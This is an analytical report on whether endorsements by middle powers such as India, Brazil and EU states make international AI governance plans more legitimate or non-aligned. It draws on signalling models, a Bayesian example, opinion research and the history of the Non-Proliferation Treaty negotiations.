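# Middle powers and the legitimacy of AI governance plans: India, Brazil and the EU states

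## Which states are middle powers, and what makes a plan legitimate or non-aligned

A middle power is a state with real diplomatic, economic or military weight that cannot set world rules alone. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers any such state other than the United States and China. Among the middle powers, other governments watch India, Brazil and the member states of the European Union (EU) most closely when someone proposes an international plan for advanced AI, such as a declaration, a treaty or a new agency. Many observers take these states' signatures as a sign that the plan is not just a tool of Washington or Beijing, and their absence as a sign that it is.

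Companies in two countries build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the position of the other countries, which face the risks of these models but must govern the products of companies they can neither license nor tax. The paper counts a country in this group if no developer headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier-AI law. Even France is in this group. Its company Mistral AI trains general-purpose models, but outside estimates put the computing used to train them below the threshold.

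### The three tests of a middle power

*The Study of Middle Powers and Their Behaviour* (Teo, 2023) sorts scholars' ways of identifying middle powers into three types, based on material capabilities, behaviour and identity. The capability test is the oldest. According to Spain's institute for strategic studies (IEEE, 2026), Carsten Holbraad in 1984 placed middle powers between the great powers and the small states by their material resources, such as the size of the economy. The behavioural test is based on common patterns in how states act inside international institutions. The identity test relies on governments' own claims to be middle powers. Australia and Canada more or less appointed themselves, a habit that the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Stuck in the Middle* describes as an endless frustration for scholars, who end up defining the category to fit the states they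 already had in mind.

Tests based on capability, conduct and self-description produce different lists of middle powers. On capability, *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) would in principle include most members of the G20, the group of large economies, apart from the United States and China. Russia would qualify on that test but not on conduct, because Patrick ties influence to a reputation for solving shared problems. Self-description excludes India, which expects to become a great power; Brazil, which prefers "major" or "emerging" power; and France, a former great power that still has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. A policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS (2026) counts India, Brazil and Poland among the states now learning to act as middle powers, and calls it somewhat cavalier to include France and Germany.

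Some of the difficulty in saying which states are middle powers comes from the term's history. The Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero wrote of middling states in the sixteenth century, but the modern usage comes mainly from Australian and Canadian diplomats of the 1940s, who wanted a recognised role for their countries in the new United Nations. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, think the concept applies less and less to the real world and belongs to history. They argue that the mid-century term implied that a middle power looks outward, works through multilateral bodies and behaves as a good citizen. Many influential states today do none of these things reliably.

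The capability test is the most usable for AI because the gap between the two leading powers and the rest is large and roughly measurable. But capability alone does not explain why it matters what a middle power signs. Patrick argues that, to be credible, such a state must also act as "nobody's deputy sheriff", a phrase borrowed from the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans.

### Carney's appeal and India's reluctance

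Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, drew new attention to the term "middle powers" at the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that the rules-based order had ruptured and that great powers now used tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that a country that negotiates alone with a hegemon negotiates from weakness and accepts what it is offered. He proposed a "third path" of coalitions that change with the issue, which he called variable geometry. On AI, he said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest data centres). He also claimed that legitimacy remains a source of power that middle powers can use together, provided that they hold allies and rivals to the same standard.

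In Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026), Thorsten Benner called Carney's statement by far the best yet by a Western head of government on how middle powers can navigate the moment. Readers further south asked whom Carney was addressing. He never made clear whether he meant the Western states that have always used the label or the large states of the Global South, whose experience of the old order was quite different. The South African Institute of International Affairs warns in *Whose Middle Power Moment?* (2026) that partners who skip this question may use the same words while expecting different things of each other.

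India is an example of what the institute has in mind. In the Hindustan Times article *The middle-power question that New Delhi faces today*, Happymon Jacob describes a government that is both drawn to the middle-power idea and resistant to it. It is drawn to the idea because it fears a "G2", a world in which Washington and Beijing settle the large questions between themselves, and a strong group of states in the middle makes that harder. It resists partly out of pride. India has nuclear weapons and more than 1.4 billion people, sees itself as a future pole of world politics, and does not want to be grouped with San Marino and Liechtenstein. Both of those states signed the declaration of Partners for Multilateralism, the platform that India, Brazil and the EU helped to launch in September 2026. Jacob's more serious reason is that the classic middle powers were rule-takers. Canada and Australia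 made marginal improvements to an order that the United States had designed and paid for, whereas India has spent decades demanding a share in writing the rules.

S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, therefore chose his words carefully at a Munich Security Conference meeting in New Delhi on 4 October 2026. He spoke of "emerging and middle powers", as IANS's *Substantial agenda for emerging and middle powers to cooperate* (2026) reports. The word "emerging" leaves room for India to keep rising. According to Republic World's *Emerging and Middle Powers Seek Greater Relevance Amid US-China Rivalry*, he applied it both to countries such as India that are growing after centuries of colonisation and to countries that are leaving the comfort of old alliances. He also argued against a strict definition of middle powers, because a country can matter through one speciality, as the Netherlands does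 in semiconductors. Jacob predicts that India will attend the meetings, use the vocabulary and sign the declarations for as long as the coalitions deliver something.

### From non-alignment to multi-alignment

India avoided taking sides between great powers long before the current debate. In April 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia, where they condemned colonialism and urged states to abstain from collective defence arrangements that served the particular interests of a big power. Communist China attended, as did American allies such as Turkey and Pakistan, so Bandung was not yet a gathering of the non-aligned. The Non-Aligned Movement dates from the Belgrade conference of September 1961, to which Brazil sent only an observer. The movement's 25 founding states, including India, had agreed to exclude countries belonging to military alliances made in the context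 of great-power conflict.

The Non-Aligned Movement let its members lean toward one bloc and accept help from both. According to Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, members refused alliances, played East and West off against each other for finance and technology, and used their numbers at the United Nations. India, for example, signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971 that obliged the two to consult if either came under attack. In Dye's account, the memory of colonial rule and a shared interest in bargaining jointly held this mixed group together. Both weakened as the founding generation left office and the economies of members such as Indonesia and Zambia diverged.

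India then moved closer to the United States while keeping its other partnerships. Its 1998 nuclear tests brought Western sanctions, but they also led to the first deep strategic talks between the two governments in decades, according to an essay from the think tank CIRSD. India's fast economic growth and American worry about China strengthened the relationship further.

The resulting policy is multi-alignment, which means forming partnerships with rival powers at the same time to keep freedom of choice, whereas non-alignment meant refusing alliances with either camp. Jaishankar explained the change in his October speech, which Zee News' *US lonelier power, rising China* (2026) reports. He said one version of a third way would be to stay away from everyone, but interdependence rules that out, so states must engage while they hedge and diversify. He called this "advancing by hedging". It requires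 little of a partner, since in his view countries can work together if they have "enough touch points".

The international-relations scholar Amitav Acharya, whom Dye summarises, compares the world to a multiscreen cinema where states choose which order to join issue by issue. A country might side with one group on AI and another on sanctions. Dye objects that the two superpowers can make this harder. Each leads in parts of the technology that everyone else needs, from AI models to semiconductors, and may attach conditions to access that push a buyer to pick a side. Multi-alignment therefore works as long as neither superpower insists on exclusivity.

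### Three different claims to independence

If a middle power's endorsement is valuable because the country is independent, the kind of independence matters, and India, Brazil and the EU states are independent in different ways.

India has no alliance with either leading AI power and has partnerships with nearly everyone. It belongs to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS, the group of large non-Western economies that includes China and Russia. According to the speech list of India's Ministry of External Affairs, foreign minister Jaishankar met his Russian counterpart on 13 May 2026, welcomed the BRICS ministers to New Delhi on the 14th, met the American secretary of state on the 24th and addressed the Quad on the 26th. This record supports the claim that India decides issue by issue. It also means that India's support for one plan is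 little evidence of whether it will reject a rival one.

Brazil, like India, is a member of BRICS, and it has no alliance with China. Brazil and the United States are both parties to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a mutual-defence pact for the Americas, but the treaty has no integrated military command like NATO's, and Brazil does not conduct its foreign policy as a US ally. Patrick describes close economic ties with both China and the United States, neither of which Brazil treats as exclusive. Brazilian diplomats draw on a separate tradition, Latin American thinking about autonomy, which SAIIA lists beside Bandung as a source of ideas that Carney's admirers thought were new. Brazil's weak point is the continuity of its foreign policy, and Dye recalls how quickly President Jair Bolsonaro reversed the country's earlier diplomatic positions.

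Of the 27 EU states, 23 belong to NATO and rely on American protection, so they cannot claim independence in security. Patrick finds no European ally willing to endanger that protection, despite how badly relations with Washington have gone. A government in the Global South may reasonably wonder how far these states can depart from an American position. The four EU states outside NATO are Austria, Ireland, Cyprus and Malta. Austria's constitutional law commits it to permanent neutrality, while Ireland stays out of military alliances as a matter of policy. Both are still part of the Western economy, so being outside the American alliance does not place them midway between the United States and China.

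The EU does have its own law and a market that AI companies want to sell in. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of the provisions bearing on general-purpose AI were in binding law, and that none outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. It is less certain whether the EU's AI Act of 2024 changes what developers do. European privacy law spread abroad because companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and saw no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Sceptics cited by Schwab and colleagues reply that companies can comply with AI rules market by market, selling the same model everywhere but supplying the full paperwork only in Europe. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customise for each market. Anton Leicht, another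 sceptic, points to repeated delays and to the political fragility of enforcement against frontier developers. The fragility of enforcement is the most damaging objection, because most of the governments that would have to back enforcement against American companies also depend on the United States for their defence.

### Legitimate, non-aligned, or both

Legitimacy has two senses. A governance arrangement has perceived legitimacy if states and publics believe it has the right to make rules, which surveys can partly measure. It has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right, whatever anyone believes. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane drew this distinction for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006).

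A signature is imperfect evidence of legitimacy in either sense. Carney borrowed an image from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer under communist rule puts a slogan in his window to avoid trouble rather than out of belief. Carney said governments had done much the same with the old order. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough for legitimacy in the normative sense, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have no real alternative to signing. They also ask that an institution avoid serious injustice, bring benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and keep to its own declared procedures and goals. But they give special weight to the continuing consent of democracies, which is one principled reason to care about India, Brazil and the EU states in particular.

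The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether those who live under the rules had a fair part in making them, and output legitimacy depends on whether the rules solve the problem. Much of the Global South's complaint about existing institutions concerns input. Five states hold a veto in the Security Council, and developing countries have a minority of the votes on the board of the International Monetary Fund, as Dye notes. Germany also has a grievance about input. It meets India, Brazil and Japan as the G4, and News On AIR's *EAM S Jaishankar meets his counterparts from G-4 countries in Germany* (2026) reports that they discussed "reformed multilateralism" in February 2026. Carney's defence of the old order was about output. In his account, governments put up with uneven rules because American dominance helped to supply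 open sea lanes and a stable financial system, and the bargain failed when they came to see integration as a means of coercion.

A plan is non-aligned if most states do not see it as serving one leading AI power against the other. This is separate from legitimacy, and a plan can have either without the other. If the United States and its allies openly negotiated a treaty on testing frontier models before release, every member's parliament ratified it and any member could leave, the treaty would have a good claim to make rules for its members. China would still see it as an American instrument. If the United States and China instead wrote the same treaty between themselves and made acceptance a condition of access to their models, it would be non-aligned, because it would favour neither power over the other. It would also be the G2 that India fears. Some 190 states would live under rules they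 had no part in writing, and the treaty's claim to legitimacy would rest entirely on whether it worked.

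## How an endorsement from outside both camps changes the way a plan is judged

Few people who judge an international plan can check it for themselves. A foreign ministry may read every clause of a proposed AI treaty and still not know what its sponsor intends, and most citizens will never read it. Both can look at which governments accepted the plan and ask whether those governments would have refused a worse one. Political scientists developed this reasoning about advisers to political leaders and then about United Nations approval of war, and most of it applies to plans for AI.

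### Why an adviser's leanings matter

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a decision maker who must act on imperfect advice. He showed that, under certain conditions, a rational leader does better to consult someone who already leans the same way than someone neutral. Advice is useful only if it can change the decision, and a president who favours an invasion learns much more from a hawk who advises against it than from one who recommends it. Myers (1998) applied this to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of harm in a way that neutral advice cannot.

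The same logic applies to approval. Chapman (2007), in *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy*, formally models a leader who can take a proposal to an international body before asking the public at home for support. The leader and the body's pivotal member, whose vote decides the outcome, know how far the proposal would move policy from the status quo, but the public does not. This distance, x, is between 0 and 1. Each player's loss is the square of the gap between its ideal distance and the result, so each prefers the proposal to the status quo whenever x is less than twice its own ideal.

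Suppose, for illustration, that the public's ideal is 0.25 and every value of x is equally likely. Without more information, the public should say no, because x could be anything up to 1. A cautious pivotal member with an ideal of 0.2 accepts only proposals below 0.4, so if it honestly says yes, the public should agree. A bolder member with an ideal of 0.4 accepts anything up to 0.8, so the public should still say no even if that member approves. Chapman concluded that leaders have more reason to consult cautious institutions, because their approval is more convincing.

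In *Information and International Institutions Revisited*, Fey, Jo and Kenkel (2012) found errors in Chapman's published solution. Some players could do better by changing their strategies, and the public did not update its beliefs correctly. They then found equilibria (sets of strategies that no player gains by abandoning alone) in which the institution's announcement has no effect on the public. In one of these, the pivotal member supports only proposals that the leader would carry out whatever the public thought, so the public has no reason to respond. Fey and colleagues do not rule out other equilibria in which Chapman's claims hold. An endorsement can therefore inform an audience only if the audience has reason to think the endorser is giving its real opinion.

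*Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson's 2006 article on why powerful states bring their wars before international organisations, considers an organisation's whole membership instead of a single deciding vote. It draws on research on the US Congress, which found that a committee with varied members gives the full chamber more credible information than one packed with enthusiasts. Members of a coalition of the willing already wanted the policy, so outsiders learn almost nothing from their support. The Security Council is closer to the varied committee. Its fifteen members come from different regions, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto. By this reasoning, the signatures of thirty like-minded governments on an AI plan may reassure a doubtful government less than those of three that seemed unlikely to sign.

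Voeten (2005) argues in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* that governments and citizens look to the Council for political reassurance about the consequences of an intervention more than for a legal or moral verdict. The Council's decision also helps governments coordinate, because each can expect others to cooperate if the Council approves and to resist if it refuses. A public endorsement can do this where private assurances to each government could not, because every government knows that the others have seen it.

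### The worth of a signature in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, makes the argument precise. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI plan.

Suppose an observer puts the chance that an American plan is even-handed at 40 percent. An American ally would endorse an even-handed plan with probability 0.9. It would also endorse a self-serving one with probability 0.7, because it depends on American protection. If the ally endorses, the observer should now believe:

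P(even-handed, given endorsement) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.78 ≈ 46%

A non-aligned state is more selective. It endorses an even-handed plan with probability 0.6 and a self-serving one with probability only 0.1, so its endorsement raises the probability that the plan is even-handed from 40% to 0.24 / 0.30 = 80%. The calculation for a refusal is the same, with each endorsement probability subtracted from 1.

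| Who decides | Endorses if even-handed | Endorses if self-serving | Belief after endorsement | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally of the sponsor | 0.9 | 0.7 | 46% | 18% |
| Non-aligned state | 0.6 | 0.1 | 80% | 23% |
| Non-aligned state offered a side payment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 52% | 21% |

The ally's signature barely changes the observer's view of the plan, but its refusal does more damage than the non-aligned state's because allies seldom refuse. The ally's refusal is like the hawk's advice against the invasion in Calvert's example. On these numbers, an American plan would gain more from India's signature than from Poland's, and would be hurt more by Poland's refusal than by India's. The comparison would reverse for the EU states if the plan were Chinese, because most governments expect them to be wary of Beijing and would be surprised by their support.

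A state's endorsement is evidence that a plan is fair to the extent that the state signs even-handed plans more readily than self-serving ones. Being non-aligned adds nothing by itself. If a non-aligned state signs even-handed plans with probability 0.9 and self-serving ones with probability 0.7, its signature is exactly as uninformative as that of an ally with the same probabilities. This is a problem for multi-alignment. If India signs any declaration that requires little and offers something, as Happymon Jacob expects it to, its signature on a vague declaration is weak evidence that the declaration is fair. Its signature on a treaty with binding duties would be stronger evidence. Similarly, a refusal by a government that refuses nearly everything on principle is weak evidence that a plan is unfair.

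The probabilities also depend on the observer. An official in Beijing who thinks that membership of the Quad has drawn India closer to Washington will assign India probabilities close to those of a US ally, while an official in Nairobi may not. The same signature can therefore persuade officials in one capital but not in another.

A side payment (money, technology or access offered in return for joining) weakens the signal because it gives the state a reason to sign that has little to do with the plan's fairness. In the table, a side payment lowers the belief after endorsement from 80 to 52 percent. But some payments also change the plan itself. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries meet the cost of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, arguably made that treaty fairer. An observer who agrees should raise the initial belief above 40 percent and also give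 the signatures less weight.

Further endorsements help only to the extent that the endorsers decide independently. If another non-aligned state with the same standards judges the plan for itself and signs, belief that the plan is even-handed rises from 80 to 96 percent. If it simply copies the first state, belief stays at 80 percent, because it would have signed whether or not the plan was even-handed. If it copies half the time and judges for itself the other half, belief reaches about 85 percent. EU governments coordinate their foreign policies, so 27 European signatures may represent only a few independent judgements.

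A sponsor can anticipate how an observer will judge its plan. On the figures above, if the sponsor of an even-handed plan submits it to the non-aligned state, the observer's confidence that the plan is even-handed will average 57 percent, against 43 percent if the sponsor asks only its ally. For a self-serving plan, the averages are 29 and 38 percent. The sponsor of a self-serving plan therefore does better to ask only its ally, so an observer who learns that nobody approached India or Brazil has some reason to suspect the plan. That reason is weaker if the sponsor was just in a hurry, though outsiders often cannot tell whether it was.

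### Changes won in drafting

Endorsers can demand changes to a plan before they support it. The plan's reputation then improves because the plan itself is better.

Thompson's main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States sought Security Council resolutions at every stage. The Council passed twelve before the fighting, and the last authorised force on 29 November 1990. The American and British navies could enforce the trade embargo from the start, but ships passed through for weeks while Washington waited for the Council's authority. The Council granted it on 25 August, in narrower terms than the Americans wanted. They had proposed a general phrase about the minimum use of force, but China, France and the Soviet Union insisted on measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances". In November the Soviet Union wanted Iraq's withdrawal deadline set at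 31 January, and Washington wanted an earlier date. They settled on a French compromise of 15 January.

Thompson identifies four burdens that such a process places on the sponsor. It loses freedom of action, spends effort on bargaining, accepts delay and exposes itself to scrutiny afterwards. These burdens reassure other leaders because a state with larger ambitions would have been unwilling to accept them. President George H. W. Bush later cited the limits of the UN mandate as a reason for not marching on Baghdad. By November, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition of supporting an attack. Almost forty countries eventually contributed personnel, and foreign governments gave the United States $54 billion.

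The case is good evidence that approval changed what governments were willing to do, because they had put their conditions on record before the vote. It is weaker evidence that approval changed their behavior by giving them information about the policy. Thompson himself records that the American secretary of state, James Baker, spent November collecting votes with concessions and side payments, and votes won that way are less informative about the policy. Some governments may also have wanted the political cover of Council approval for its own sake.

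For an AI plan, the drafting route has the advantage that outsiders can check it by comparing an early draft with the final text. They can see, for example, whether an inspection clause that first covered only foreign laboratories was extended to the sponsor's own. But a middle power may use its leverage to win an exemption for itself, so the comparison also has to establish who gained from each change.

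### A fairer procedure

Taking part in drafting a plan can add to its legitimacy even if it changes none of the words. Scharpf described this as input legitimacy. If India and Brazil help to draft a plan, their governments can tell their parliaments that the rules are partly their own, rather than just that they found a finished text acceptable.

States do judge international bodies in this way, though researchers seldom measure it. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, noted that few studies examine what states or citizens think, and analysed what governments had said about the Council in General Assembly debates. Criticism far outweighed praise, but governments still treat the Council's approval as important. A body's approval can be informative because its members disagree with one another, even if other states think the body is unfair because they have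 no seat on it.

Procedure is also easy to fake. A sponsor can invite middle powers to a long consultation and then publish its original text unchanged. This shows up in a record of amendments but not in an attendance list.

### Compliance by large markets

Large economies can also add to a plan's output legitimacy by helping it work, even if nobody infers anything from their signatures. If the EU and India require a safety evaluation before a company may sell a frontier model to their residents, the company has a commercial reason to run one. Some proposed AI agreements go further and would have middle powers certify that the leading powers are keeping their promises.

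A government with a large market can help enforce a plan without judging whether it is fair, and a small state with little market power can still give a credible opinion of it. The EU has the market power to enforce a plan but is less credible as a judge of American ones. India might have both market power and credibility, although its many users don't give the government leverage if most of them use free versions. Companies can also respond to government pressure by withholding products. In 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation there. The threat of withholding a model is stronger when only a few companies build the most capable ones.

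### How far approval moves public opinion

The best-developed evidence comes from American public opinion about war. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter, 2004) examines changes in presidential approval around military disputes from 1945 to 2001. Presidents usually gain some popularity when a dispute begins, and the gain was up to nine percentage points larger when they had the Council's support. Chapman and Reiter found no comparable effect from the support of regional security organisations, which fits the idea that approval from like-minded states carries less information.

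Chapman (2009), in *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy*, tested the information argument more directly. If people respond to the Security Council's endorsement because it is informative, and not simply because they respect the Council, its effect should depend on who the members are and grow when their foreign-policy preferences are further from those of the United States. In disputes from 1946 to 2001, a supportive resolution was associated with a significantly larger short-term rise in presidential approval when the preferences of the other states with a veto were further from those of the United States.

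This is the closest real-world test of the claim that an unlikely endorser persuades more, and the result supports it. But the evidence is observational. Presidents choose when to approach the Council, and a Council of distant states probably approves only the most defensible wars, which the public might have supported anyway. The audience is also American, whereas the question about AI plans is mostly how people outside the sponsoring country judge them.

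Experiments deal with the problem of selection, because the researcher decides who hears about an endorsement. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Joseph Grieco and colleagues (2011) described a hypothetical military intervention to American respondents and varied whether international bodies supported it. Endorsement mattered most to people who valued such bodies and had little confidence in the president.

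Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg (2021), in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, ran an experiment with almost 10,000 residents of Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents read praise or criticism of one of five international organisations and then rated their confidence in it. Messages from national governments and civil society groups had stronger effects than messages from the organisations themselves. Whether the message concerned procedure or performance made little difference. Criticism moved opinion more than praise did, which suggests that a middle power's public refusal may hurt a plan more than its signature helps. In the Bayesian example, however, a signature from a non-aligned state that nobody has paid to join helps more than its refusal hurts. The experiment therefore suggests that people were responding to something besides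 the information in the message, perhaps because they generally give more attention to bad news.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and tests that vary which governments endorse an AI agreement are hard to find. Opinion surveys are a rougher guide. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. A median of 55 percent trusted their own country, and in India 89 percent did.

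The European lead is large, but nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU, so their residents were partly rating themselves. Pew also asked about effectiveness rather than fairness to outsiders, and did not ask people elsewhere whether they trusted India or Brazil. The survey suggests that an AI plan backed only by the United States or only by China would start with minority support in most of these countries, and that European involvement might help.

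### Measuring alignment from votes

To test any of this, researchers need to measure how politically close states are to each other. They mostly use votes in the UN General Assembly, where nearly every state takes a position on dozens of resolutions a year.

A common index of how closely two states' votes agree is S, from Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter's *Tau-b or Not Tau-b* (1999). Each vote counts as 1 for yes, 2 for an abstention and 3 for no. To calculate S, the sum of the gaps between the two states' scores is doubled, divided by the largest sum possible, and subtracted from 1. The result ranges from −1 for constant opposition to 1 for perfect agreement. For example, if two states agree on six of ten resolutions, one abstains while the other votes yes on three, and they vote in opposite ways on the last, the gaps add up to 5 out of a possible 20, so S is 1 − 2 × 5/20, or 0.5.

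S changes with the agenda. If the Assembly votes on Israel more often one year, the United States will appear to have moved away from most of the world even though no government has changed its views. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, 2017) addresses this by estimating each state's "ideal point", its position on a single line. The method allows each resolution to divide the states at a different place on the line. It uses resolutions that recur each year with nearly the same text as fixed reference points, so that a change in a state's estimated position reflects its own behaviour more than the choice of topics.

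Even good estimates measure something slightly different from what matters here. Most Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government risks little by its vote, and the contested ones are mostly about the Middle East, disarmament, colonialism and human rights. India has for decades voted with China much more often than with the United States, yet Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash in the Himalayas in 2020 and no Indian government would call China an ally. The two vote alike largely because both side with developing countries on old questions. The scoring also treats an abstention as half a no, although a government may abstain to avoid annoying two partners at once. The Assembly adopted two of its 2024 resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China, without a vote, so neither can be scored.

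A measure closer to the signalling model would record how often a state refused a sponsor's plan when it had something to lose by refusing, and how often it accepted plans that later proved fair. Building one requires case histories, and there are few comparable cases.

### Do people notice who signed?

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that anyone judges plans this way. Most citizens could not name the signatories of any AI declaration, and if they do not know whether India signed, its signature cannot change their beliefs.

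Thompson accepts that publics know little about foreign affairs and have little reason to learn more, but argues that they use shortcuts, which politicians supply. On 9 September 1990, George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev issued a sixteen-sentence joint statement on Iraq that mentioned the UN or the Security Council seven times. Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, told his citizens that Saddam Hussein was one man against the world. Such messages spread because journalists tend to base foreign policy coverage on what senior officials say. People who could not list the Council's members still had an opinion about which source to trust. In a Canadian poll of January 2003, two-thirds said they would believe the UN over the George W. Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

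This reply is more convincing for war than for AI, because an approaching war fills the news for months, while a declaration on frontier models may get one day of coverage in the business pages. India's signature probably has little direct effect on opinion in, say, Mexico or Kenya. An effect on opinion in India is more plausible. Dellmuth and Tallberg found that national governments are among the more persuasive sources of opinion about international bodies, and Pew's figure of 89 percent suggests that Indians would listen to theirs. India's endorsement would therefore affect a plan's standing in India even if nobody abroad heard about it.

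The objection hardly applies to governments, which also form their own judgements. Foreign ministries, the companies that would have to comply and the legislators who vote on ratification all read the list of signatories. In Thompson's account, leaders already understand a policy's likely effects but don't know its sponsor's intentions. One of the few things that can reveal those intentions is the sponsor's willingness to accept changes that hurt its own interests when a state that could have refused to endorse the plan asks for them.

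## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: India refused and Brazil waited thirty years

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, puts states into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and opens its nuclear industry to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Washington and Moscow wrote most of the treaty together, so few governments could see it as one superpower's instrument against the other. India and Brazil still objected to a bargain that the two strongest states had made between themselves. India fears the same kind of bargain from a "G2" today.

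### Eight states between the blocs

Disarmament talks between five NATO members and five members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, broke down in 1960. The superpowers then added eight states from outside both alliances to form the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which met in Geneva from 1962. The eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). The two superpowers chaired the committee jointly, and France never took its seat. According to the Wilson Center's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968*, the United States expected most of the committee to accept its preferences, while the Soviet Union hoped for a friendly hearing from the Global South.

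The eight were a loose group, and at one of their private meetings the Egyptian delegate opposed writing any joint paper because they were not a bloc. But an American draft treaty of 17 August 1965 gave them something to unite against. The draft, included in the 1965 report of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, would have barred non-nuclear states from making or receiving nuclear weapons, and nuclear states from handing them over or helping anyone build them. The preamble had some hopeful phrases, but nothing in the draft required the nuclear states to reduce their own arsenals.

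The eight replied on 15 September with a joint memorandum that called a non-proliferation treaty "only a means to an end", which was nuclear disarmament. They said a ban on the spread of weapons should therefore be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and to limit, reduce and eliminate existing stocks. In a second memorandum that day, they asked for an end to all nuclear tests, including underground tests, which a 1963 treaty still allowed.

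The day before, Italy, a NATO member, had proposed that non-nuclear states each renounce nuclear weapons for a fixed number of years. Before that period ended, they would consult one another about renewing the promise, taking into account how far disarmament had progressed. Unlike the eight's memorandum, this would have given the non-nuclear states recurring leverage.

The eight then took their case to the UN General Assembly in New York, where they found support well beyond the non-aligned states. Japan, an American ally, endorsed the memorandum and asked that nuclear and non-nuclear powers share the sacrifices equally, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1360th Meeting* (1965). On 19 November 1965 the Assembly adopted the eight's draft as resolution 2028 (XX), with no votes against. The resolution set five principles for the treaty:

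1. It should have no loopholes that let nuclear or non-nuclear powers spread nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly, in any form.
2. It should contain an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
3. It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
4. It should have acceptable and workable provisions to make it effective.
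5. It should not affect the right of groups of states to make regional treaties that keep their territories free of nuclear weapons.

In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965), a delegate from Cyprus observed that the principles drew on American, Soviet and non-aligned positions. This helps to explain why nobody opposed them, but it also made them vague. The superpowers could therefore later claim that their text contained an "acceptable balance", and India could reply that it failed the Assembly's own test.

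### What the eight gained and what they did not

For much of the next two years, the hardest argument was between the superpowers, over the Soviet Union's demand to rule out any arrangement that gave West Germany a share in controlling NATO's nuclear weapons. After settling this, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967, still without an article on disarmament.

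Mexico led the effort to amend the draft treaty. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, a briefing based on declassified American records, describes how the American negotiator Adrian Fisher and his Soviet counterpart Alexei Roshchin reworked the proposals of the Mexican diplomat Jorge Castañeda until both governments could accept them. The main results in the final treaty were Article IV on peaceful nuclear technology, Article VI on disarmament, and Article VII on the right to create regional nuclear-free zones.

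Mexico wanted the nuclear states to negotiate towards specific agreements, including a ban on all tests, an end to weapons production and the elimination of stockpiles. Article VI of the treaty instead obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on "effective measures" to end the arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament. Sweden secured the words "at an early date", but the article has no deadline and lists no particular measures. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that the duty includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding.

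The result was more mixed on peaceful technology. Mexico's draft, which the U.S. Mission cabled to Washington in *The Mexican Amendments*, gave states with advanced nuclear industries a "duty to contribute" to nuclear energy elsewhere. The final Article IV (reprinted in International Peace Institute, 2010) softened this to "shall also co-operate in contributing". But it covers the exchange of equipment and materials, while Mexico's paragraph mentioned only information.

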